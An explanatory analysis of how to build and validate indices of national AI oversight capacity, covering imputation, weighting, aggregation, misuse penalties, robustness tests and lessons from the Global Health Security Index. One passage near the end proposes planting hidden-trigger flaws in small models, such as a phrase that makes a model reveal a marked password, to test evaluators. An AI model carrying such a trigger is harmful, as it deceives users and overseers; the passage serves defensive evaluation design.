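The OECD handbook warns that most imputation methods assume the gaps are random, or at least explained by other data. Rich households, for example, are less likely to report their income. Secrecy about AI oversight is also unlikely to be random, and imputation rewards it mainly in the states that have done least. If C's true practice score were 10, full disclosure would give it an average of 50, which is 6.7 points lower than its average under imputation. A state with a true practice score of 50 would instead lose 6.7 points by staying silent.

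Scoring missing evidence as zero removes the reward for secrecy but treats secret work as no work. Giving each country a range of possible scores avoids both problems. If a producer must also rank countries, it should use the lower end of the range, so that secrecy never raises a country's rank.

The Global Index on Responsible AI uses two of these treatments. A country gets zero for a policy topic if researchers find no framework or initiative. But where data are missing from the 15 indicators of general conditions, which come from other organisations, Adeleke and colleagues use averages for the same region and income group. Those indicators cover 96.4 percent of countries on average, but the gaps are concentrated in a few places. Palestine lacks eight of the 15 and Kosovo lacks seven. Kosovo scores zero for AI policy, so nearly all of its final score of 18.59 comes from the 15 indicators,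 seven of which are estimated. It still ranks just above Tajikistan, which scores 10.56 for AI policy.

When the index's auditors recalculated the ranks without imputation, Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved ten or more places. The auditors could not rule out that the method, rather than policy, had influenced these two results.

### Putting indicators on one scale

The usual way to rescale an indicator is the min-max formula, which Doing Business also used:

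rescaled score = (value − worst value) ÷ (best value − worst value) × 100

Suppose a country with no evaluators earns 0 points and one with 100 earns 100. Country A, with 20 evaluators, then earns 20 points, and country B, with 50, earns 50. Many index producers set the top of the scale at the best value in their sample instead of a fixed target. If the leading country then grew from 100 evaluators to 200, A would drop to 10 points and B to 25, although neither had lost any evaluators.

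A common alternative is the z-score:

z-score = (value − average) ÷ standard deviation

A z-score shows how far a country is from the average, measured in standard deviations, which reflect how widely countries are spread. A country's z-score can change when other countries' values do, and the OECD handbook notes that extreme values have a greater effect on the result. Ranking countries on each indicator avoids the problem of extreme values but discards the distances between countries, so having one more evaluator than the next country counts as much as having 50 more.

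The Global Index measures some scores against a fixed target and others against the best result found. A policy score of 100 means a country earned all 22 available points. In four of the five civil society subject areas, a score of 100 means it matched the best result researchers found, which was 0.8125 out of a possible 1. Fixed targets are better for measuring oversight capacity because a country's score then changes only when the country itself changes.

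### What weights do

A weighted average multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

score = w₁ × law + w₂ × resources + w₃ × practice, where the weights add up to 1

Weights in an average work as exchange rates between indicators, as the OECD handbook points out, although people usually think of them as measures of importance. If law has a weight of 60 percent and the others, including practice, have 20 percent each, one extra point for law makes up for losing three points for practice.

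Let w be the weight of law, with resources and practice sharing the rest equally. Then:

A = 90w + 15(1 − w) = 15 + 75w

B = 45w + 50(1 − w) = 50 − 5w

A and B score the same when w is 35/80, or about 44 percent. B leads at lower weights and A at higher ones. At 60 percent, A leads 60 points to 47.

Experts can set weights by dividing 100 points among the components. The Global Index's core team did this for the first edition, and the second edition adapts the result, giving 60 percent to AI policy, 10 percent to civil society engagement and 30 percent to general enabling conditions. Adeleke and colleagues say they gave civil society a low weight partly because the data are uneven in quality. Weighting by data quality is common, but the OECD handbook warns that it can favour whatever is easiest to measure. In AI oversight, statutes are much easier to measure than practice, so an index weighted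 by data quality would probably put A ahead of B.

The published weights also hide others. The Global Index gives its five subject areas equal weight, but they contain different numbers of indicators, and an indicator counts for more when it has fewer neighbours. Multiplying the weights at each level gives these shares of the total score, before any penalty:

| Indicator | Share of the total |
|---|---|
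| Policy on gender equality | 4% |
| Policy on AI safety and security | 3% |
| Share of electricity from low-carbon sources | 3% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.2% |

It is hard to see why low-carbon electricity should count two and a half times as much as cybersecurity, even if it belongs in a broad index of responsible AI. The same multiplication shows that a country can earn 44 of the index's 100 points for policy documents but only 16 for initiatives. An index of oversight capacity should publish each indicator's final share of the score, because readers are unlikely to work it out themselves.

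### Three rules for combining scores

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and, with three equally weighted components, takes the cube root:

geometric mean = (law × resources × practice)^(1/3)

A third rule caps the law score at the practice score before averaging:

capped score = (the lower of law and practice + resources + practice) ÷ 3

| Rule, with equal weights | A | B | A with 10 more points for law | A with 10 more points for practice |
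|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 40.0 | 48.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Geometric mean | 26.2 | 48.3 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| Law capped at practice | 13.3 | 48.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a country can offset inaction with documents. Country A gains the same 3.3 points whether it improves its laws or its practice, and improving the laws is usually cheaper. The geometric mean makes this harder. If A's practice score fell from 10 to 9, its law score would have to rise from 90 to 100 to compensate. Under the cap, improving its laws doesn't raise A's score at all until its practice improves.

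Changing the weight of law shows how much each rule can resist a poor choice of weights.

| Weight of law | Arithmetic mean, A and B | Geometric mean, A and B | Cap, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 40.0 and 48.3 | 26.2 and 48.3 | 13.3 and 48.3 |
| 60% | 60.0 and 47.0 | 42.9 and 46.9 | 12.0 and 47.0 |
| 70% | 67.5 and 46.5 | 51.7 and 46.4 | 11.5 and 46.5 |
| A overtakes B at | 44% | 65% | Never |

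No set of weights can put A ahead under the cap, because A's capped scores of 10, 20 and 10 are all lower than B's.

A serious flaw of the geometric mean here is that a single zero makes the whole score zero. A country with excellent evaluators and a long record of voluntary tests, but no AI statute, would score the same as one with nothing. The Global Index's auditors found many zeros when they tried this rule, so they added 50 to every pillar score before taking the geometric mean and subtracted 50 afterwards. The same adjustment would raise A from 26.2 to 33.8, more than halfway back to its arithmetic mean, so it also weakens the penalty for inaction.

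The cap is the best of the three rules for discouraging paper compliance. It works in one direction only, so it doesn't penalise a country that does more than its laws require. The World Internet Conference applies a similar idea to incident reporting, where rules alone are not enough for Tier A.

A cap also has drawbacks. A government that passes a good law gets no credit until officials use it, and some powers should rarely be needed. Realistic exercises should therefore count as practice. The producer should also apply the cap separately to each of the four oversight tasks. Otherwise, a busy testing office could earn its country credit for a power of withdrawal that no one can use. The cap also widens the range of possible scores when evidence is missing. Country C's range grows from 46.7–80 to 20–80 because the credit for its laws now depends on practice that outsiders cannot see.

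### How a penalty put Norway ahead of the Netherlands

The Global Index's deduction for documented government misuse of AI takes the form of a multiplier:

final score = average of five subject areas × multiplier

The multiplier is 1 for no cases, 0.96 for one, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more. The scores published by Adams and colleagues show the multiplier's effect on the top seven countries.

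| Country | Average of five areas | Multiplier | Final score | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 77.23 | 0.90 | 69.51 | 1st, 5th |
| France | 75.61 | 0.93 | 70.32 | 2nd, 4th |
| Norway | 75.26 | 1.00 | 75.26 | 3rd, 1st |
| Germany | 74.17 | 0.93 | 68.98 | 4th, 6th |
| Italy | 72.71 | 1.00 | 72.71 | 5th, 2nd |
| United Kingdom | 72.33 | 0.93 | 67.27 | 6th, 7th |
| Ireland | 71.39 | 1.00 | 71.39 | 7th, 3rd |

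The three countries with no documented misuse took the first three places. Even one documented case would have put the Netherlands behind Norway, with 74.1 points.

The detection bias that Adams and colleagues warn about could lower an open country's score more than a closed one's for the same conduct. Suppose the governments of an open country and a closed one each misuse AI in four ways, and researchers have a 90 percent chance of finding each case in the open country but only 10 percent in the closed one. On average, the open country would lose 9.5 percent of its score and the closed one 1.5 percent.

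The published scores fit this concern. The 35 penalised countries average about 31 for civil society engagement, compared with about 13 for the rest. But countries with active civil society groups may also use more AI, which would give their governments more chances to misuse it. Researchers also found cases of misuse in Belarus, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia, so some misuse is discovered even in closed political systems. The penalty probably reflects both misuse and the chance of discovery, but nobody can tell from the index how much each contributes.

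The penalty is also a crude measure of misuse. Researchers could record only one case in each category, so a small programme counts as much as a nationwide one. The Netherlands and China have the same multiplier, 0.90. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may not capture the scale or severity of misuse. An index of oversight capacity would do better to list documented misuse beside the score and note whether journalists and campaigners in that country are free to look for it.

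### How far the ranks can move

A robustness test recalculates an index under other reasonable choices and records how much each country moves:

rank range = best rank to worst rank across all versions

The nine comparisons of A and B above are a small robustness test. B leads in six and A in three, so a headline that simply put either country first would omit the comparisons in which the other leads.

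Auditors ran a much larger test on the Global Index, using an adapted version of the Joint Research Centre's *COIN Tool*, which checks composite indices statistically. They combined seven ways of rescaling, three sets of weights and two kinds of mean, then added five methods based on ranks or pairwise comparisons, for a total of 47 versions. In the versions that kept linear rescaling and the arithmetic mean, about a third of countries moved by five places or fewer, another third by six to ten, and the rest by more than ten.

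The ranges that Adeleke and colleagues publish come from 15 of these versions, without each country's best and worst result.

| Country | Published rank | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 5–13 |
| Kyrgyz Republic | 31 | 28–37 |
| Singapore | 40 | 38–51 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

China's published rank is close to the best in its range and South Africa's is close to the worst, mostly because policy makes up 60 percent of the score. China scores 50.9 for AI policy and South Africa 10.8, but South Africa does better on the other two pillars. With the published weights, China leads 43.6 to 29.7. If all three pillars counted equally, it would lead only 39.8 to 39.1.

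Single indicators affect the ranking much less. Removing low-carbon electricity, the most influential one, moved countries by a total of 34 places, or about a quarter of a place on average.

Using the geometric mean changed the ranks most, especially with equal weights, because it lowers the scores of countries with zeros or very uneven results. But the published ranges leave it out. Adeleke and colleagues argue that ranges based on averages are easier to interpret and consistent with the index's own assumptions, and that letting strengths offset weaknesses is useful in a field this young. Those are fair reasons, but the ranges don't show how much a country's rank depends on documents making up for inaction. The audit also applied the misuse penalty in every version. Norway's range of 1–1 suggests that its rank is certain, but it would have come third without the penalty.

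The ranges for the Kyrgyz Republic and Singapore do not overlap, so the Kyrgyz lead doesn't depend much on rescaling or weights. But as with the Worldwide Governance Indicators, such tests cannot detect a mistake in the evidence that every version of the score uses.

### A single score or a profile

Some critics oppose combining indicators at all. The OECD handbook quotes Andrew Sharpe's 2004 description of these "non-aggregators", who would publish a good set of indicators without a combined score because they consider any weights arbitrary. The economist Martin Ravallion used the term "mashup index" for composites whose design neither theory nor established practice settles, and he criticised their producers for leaving the trade-offs between components unclear. An index of AI oversight would fit this description well, because no theory establishes how many model tests are worth one power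 of withdrawal. A state without that power also cannot make up for it by running more tests.

The World Internet Conference similarly does not add up its tiers. Its chart groups countries by income and lists them alphabetically within each group, so that no country appears to be the winner.

Defenders of a single score reply that it can describe something real as well as attract attention. It can also help with accountability, because an opposition politician can easily ask why the country scored 30, whereas a minister with 22 separate results can publicise the best one. Even if no total is published, a journalist can produce one in a few minutes by counting each country's top tiers, giving every indicator equal weight without thinking about it.

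The case for a profile is stronger for AI oversight, because the total doesn't show which task a state cannot perform, and that is the information that matters most. The table shows a possible profile for country C, with the cap applied to each task, after a verifier has seen some of the country's secret records.

| Task | Law | Resources | Practice | Score | What is known about practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
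| Obtain access and information | 80 | 60 | 20–80 | 33–73 | Verifier confirmed some early access; the rest is secret |
| Judge risk independently | 70 | 80 | 50–70 | 60–73 | Verifier checked a sample of tests |
| Compel or restrict | 90 | 40 | 10 | 20 | One order, which the developer ignored |
| Respond to incidents | 80 | 60 | 0–90 | 20–77 | No records released |

A producer who also wants an overall figure can average Country C's scores on the four tasks, which gives a range of 33 to 61. Country B's 48.3 falls inside that range, so the two countries should appear as tied. The profile of task scores is more useful than the tie because it shows that C's testers are fairly good but the country cannot reliably make a developer obey. Confidential evidence is unlikely to change that finding.

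Each country's headline could name the task with its lowest firm score, which for C is compelling or restricting developers. Journalists would have one fact to report and opposition politicians one question to ask, and C's government could not improve that result by passing another law. The producer should print the date of the evidence beside each row and publish the data so that anyone who prefers other weights can apply them.

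## Testing whether the measure predicts performance

A country's profile can rest on careful evidence and still not show how well its officials would handle a dangerous model. AI oversight is too new for a full test of whether such profiles predict performance, but COVID-19 provided one for health security, appearing about two months after researchers published a large index of countries' preparedness.

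### An index published just before a pandemic

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Economist Intelligence Unit and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, released the Global Health Security Index in October 2019. CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reports that 110 researchers collected the data from open sources and 21 experts reviewed the work. The index covers 195 countries and uses 140 questions, grouped into 34 indicators and six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, following international norms, and wider risks such as political instability. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The world average was about 40.

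Both countries then had severe epidemics. In NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19*, the producers replied that capacity is not enough if a country doesn't fully use it. They also pointed out that the index had recorded serious American weaknesses, including a zero for public confidence in government and 175th place for access to healthcare. The overall score of 83.5 did not show either weakness.

The distinction between having a capacity and using it is sound, but an index's producer can use it to explain away any failure by a country with a high score. To test the index properly, the producer has to state beforehand which results would count against it.

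### Why studies of the same index disagree

Early studies found nothing to support the Global Health Security index's ranking of countries. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, studied 26 countries that had detected cases imported from China by 20 February 2020. Countries that the index rated "most prepared" took a median of 26 days from the end of 2019 to detect their first case. The middle group took 30 days, and the "least prepared" group, which had only two countries, took 27. The number of infected travellers likely to arrive from China was a much better predictor. Countries with higher scores also had more reported deaths per million by July 2020, but this association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the share of people over 65.

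The result can also depend on the date of the comparison. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared preparedness scores with COVID-19 death rates in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher-scoring countries had higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher-scoring countries had lower death rates.

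Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for two problems in 183 countries. Countries with weak health systems miss many COVID-19 deaths, so the researchers used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, for 2020 and 2021. Rich countries also have older populations, so they calculated a ratio:

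mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died at the American COVID-19 rate

If a country had 1,000 excess deaths and the ages of its population predicted 500, its ratio is 2. The table shows how much these choices change the result. A positive correlation means countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths.

| Deaths compared with the index | Study | Correlation |
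|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths per million to 1 July 2020 | Haider and colleagues | +0.31 |
| Deaths per head in larger EU countries and the UK, early in the pandemic | Goldschmidt | +0.52 |
| The same countries by July 2021 | Goldschmidt | −0.55 |
| Excess deaths per head, 2020–2021 | Ledesma and colleagues | +0.11 |
| Excess deaths adjusted for age, 2020–2021 | Ledesma and colleagues | −0.39 |

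After Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for national income, a score five points higher on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, a fairly large difference given the world average of 1.79. They mainly used the 2021 edition, whose producers had already seen a year of the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

However, the association vanished when Ledesma and colleagues replaced the excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They note that these alternatives rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which could bring back the original problem. They may be right, but nobody knows the true number of deaths in countries that register few of them. The GHS Index website also lists NTI among the researchers' employers, so one of the index's producers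 helped to test it. Independent work supports part of their explanation. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) attributes the puzzle largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in highly developed countries.

The largest study to find no useful association was *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022). It examined infections per head and deaths per infection in 177 countries up to September 2021. It adjusted infections for factors such as season, altitude and income, and deaths per infection for factors such as age, body weight and smoking. Neither outcome had a meaningful association with the index.

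Higher trust in other people was associated with fewer infections. If the association is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust might have prevented about 40 percent of infections, with a range of 24 to 51 percent. But about 61 percent of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

The Lancet analysis also used IHME's estimates, so the data source does not explain why it disagrees with Ledesma and colleagues. The outcomes differ, because excess deaths include people who died when hospitals could not treat other illnesses. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for more factors, including some that a good health system may improve, such as smoking. Adjusting for those could hide part of the benefit of preparedness. The period studied may also matter. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that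 a 10 percent higher score was associated with 13.5 percent fewer estimated infections 100 days after the first reported case, but only 9.1 percent fewer after 300 days.

The index may also have measured wealth and good government more than preparedness. Jang, Choi and colleagues studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026). Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association weakened once they separated advanced from emerging economies, and was not significant in most years. Smaller groups make any association harder to detect, so preparedness may still have had an effect.

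In the data of Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness, one part of the index, had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio, stronger than the −0.39 for the whole index. The correlations were weaker for having a national emergency plan (−0.23) and for exercising response plans (−0.12). The index probably carried some information about how countries would fare, but a general rating of their governments could have provided most of it.

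### What outside evaluators change

The International Health Regulations are binding rules that require states to be able to detect and control outbreaks. Each state scores its own capacities every year and can also volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation, in which international experts assess many of the same capacities.

*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared governments' scores for themselves with scores from external evaluations completed in the same year. It matched 1,445 pairs of scores from 108 evaluations of 93 states between 2016 and 2023. On a scale of 0 to 100, governments' own scores were 13 points higher on average than the external scores. The gap was more than 20 points for early-warning surveillance and emergency response.

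The average gap fell from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 6 in 2022–2023, when 25 of 28 indicators no longer differed significantly. Bishowkarma and colleagues, who work for the World Health Organization, credit improvements to its assessment tools. But the latest period had only 22 evaluations, so the test could easily have missed real differences. Officials may also score themselves more modestly when they expect outsiders to check. *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations* (Tsai and Turbat, 2020) raises this possibility about an earlier fall in self-reported scores. Tsai and Turbat also found that more developed countries had about three times the odds of a large gap, so inflated scores are a problem in richer states too.

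Self-reports can still put countries in roughly the right order. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations* reports correlations of 0.51 to 0.79 between matching self-reported and external scores. An AI index could therefore collect self-reports from every country and send evaluators to a random sample of them each year. It should not subtract the average inflation of 13 points from every score. Self-reported scores exceeded external ones by 8 points in Europe and 23 in South-East Asia, so a flat deduction would unfairly lower the scores of governments that had reported honestly.

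External evaluation removes some of the inflation in countries' self-assessments, but it does not make the scores predictive. Bollyky and colleagues found that Joint External Evaluation scores had no meaningful association with COVID-19 outcomes either.

### What cybersecurity scores leave out

The Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations is the most widely used measure of national cybersecurity capacity. Assessors have used it more than 120 times in over 85 countries. They hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil-society groups, then rate the country on subjects such as law, skills and technical standards, using five stages from "start-up" to "dynamic".

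*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) compares this model with what people experience at home. In earlier fieldwork in Jordan, household members and visitors often did not know that smart devices were recording them and had no practical way to complain. Under the model, a data-protection law raises a country's maturity even if its residents have never heard of the law.

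They then read 15 published country reports. Twelve, including the report on Switzerland, one of the most advanced countries in the sample, clearly described complaint channels that people rarely used or could not easily reach. The other three did so in part. None of the 15 examined who within a household controls a connected device. Albayaydh and Flechais propose testing complaint channels by having researchers pose as ordinary residents and count the steps needed to lodge a complaint.

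Their evidence is fairly good on what the assessments miss. It is weaker on how common the problems are, because they collected no new household data and no second person coded the reports independently. They also did not compare scores with attacks, so the study cannot show whether more mature countries are harder to hack. Such a comparison would have the same problem as the early COVID-19 studies, because rich countries have more computers worth attacking and are better able to notice attacks.

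### What can stand in for disasters

Frontier AI is harder to study than either field. Disasters are rare, and a model released in one country can do harm in all the others. A state may be harmed by a model it had no power to stop, even if its oversight is excellent, or stay safe with no oversight because another state's institute found the danger. The harm a country suffers is therefore a poor test of its score, and researchers need to look at what its government does.

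Smaller incidents are more common, so they give more chances to compare governments. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study of 2010 to 2016 which found that 10 percent higher self-reported capacity was associated with 14 to 20 percent fewer cross-border disease events. For AI, researchers could take past incidents that affected users in many countries and record how long each government took to warn the public or obtain the developer's records. They should adjust for the number of users in each country, as Haider and colleagues did for travellers. They must also exclude any incident that already counted towards the score, or they would be comparing the index with itself.

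The organisers of an exercise can plant faults for a testing office to find. They might send each office 12 small models, tossing a coin for each one to decide whether to plant a harmless flaw, such as a hidden phrase that makes the model reveal a marked password. An office that only guessed would get at least 10 right about 2 percent of the time. The set needs clean models because otherwise an office could get full marks by calling every model flawed. The organisers can then give the office's findings to the officials who issue orders, and measure how long those officials take to respond.

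**Blind rescoring.** A second team should score the same evidence without seeing the first team's answers or, where possible, the countries' names. A reviewer who has seen an answer may simply accept it. Two teams will also agree sometimes by luck, so the producer should report:

agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both teams answer "yes" to 70 percent of the questions, they would agree on 58 percent by chance. Actual agreement of 80 percent is then only 0.52 when corrected for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Comparing their answers tests whether the scoring rules are clear, but not whether they measure the right thing.

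**National income.** Researchers should check whether the score predicts anything that income does not. Let a be the correlation between the score and the quality of the response, b the correlation between the score and income, and c the correlation between income and the response:

adjusted correlation = (a − b × c) ÷ √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²))

If a is 0.5, b is 0.7 and c is 0.6, the adjustment reduces the correlation from 0.5 to only 0.14. The same check with a general rating of government effectiveness would be harder to pass, because that rating predicted COVID-19 deaths well.

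The producer of an AI index should deposit the scores, the outcome to be predicted, the adjustments and the date of the analysis with an independent archive before the exercise or incident takes place. Otherwise, researchers can try many analyses and report the one that favors the index. Those who studied COVID-19, for example, could choose among several dates, death estimates and adjustments. Three dates, three estimates and two sets of adjustments allow 18 analyses. If an index were worthless and the 18 tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 percent level would be 60 percent. Real analyses overlap, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

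### What 24 countries can establish

Suppose a producer scores 24 countries, the number in the World Internet Conference's assessment, and registers the prediction that higher-scoring countries will respond faster. Every country then receives the same alert about the same planted problem, and observers record the hours until an authorised official signs an order.

The correlation is 0.40, about as strong as the most favourable worldwide COVID-19 result. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 0.69, so the score could be a strong predictor or useless. A correlation of zero would also be inconclusive, because its interval would run from −0.40 to 0.40.

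The table shows the chance that such a test would give a statistically significant result, and how many countries the test would need to include for that chance to reach 80 percent.

| True correlation | Chance with 24 countries | Countries needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 89% | 20 |
| 0.4 | 49% | 47 |
| 0.3 | 29% | 85 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 194 |

Dividing the 24 countries into two equal income groups makes a correlation even harder to detect, because within a group of 12 only one above about 0.58 would be statistically significant.

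Repeating the exercise is easier than adding countries, since few governments have an office that could take part. A single response time depends partly on luck, such as whether the right lawyer was away. Suppose lasting differences between countries explain 40 percent of the variation in one exercise, and the score has a correlation of 0.6 with those differences. The score's expected correlation with one response time is then 0.38, and the test has about a 45 percent chance of detecting it. Averaging four exercises per country raises the expected correlation to 0.51 and the chance of detecting it to about 73 percent. Each exercise needs a new problem, because otherwise it would only test whether officials remember the last one.

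### Whether to publish an untested measure

A critic could argue that nobody should publish a measure of AI oversight until researchers have validated it against outcomes. The Global Health Security Index makes this a serious objection. Its *Methodology* now says that readers should not treat the framework as predictive, and that its public sources cannot capture matters such as the average time between identifying an emergency and starting a response. Yet a reader who saw the United States ranked first could reasonably have expected it to do well in a pandemic.

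The objection is convincing against an overall rank, which people are likely to read as a forecast, but much weaker against the individual facts that the rank is based on. If no authority in a country can order a developer to withdraw a model, the government needs to know that before a disaster, and it is true whether or not it correlates with past disasters. Aviation auditors likewise publish each state's results, even though accidents are too rare to test whether a single state's score predicts them.

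Holding back the measure would also leave ministers with the existing readiness indices, which reward documents more than this measure does and which nobody has validated as measures of oversight either. The producer should instead publish the task profile without a rank, describe it as a record of what officials can do and have done, and print the blind rescoring and exercise results beside it. It should also say in advance what would lead it to drop an indicator. For example, if countries with more evaluators found no more planted flaws than other countries over several rounds, the producer should drop the headcount from the score.
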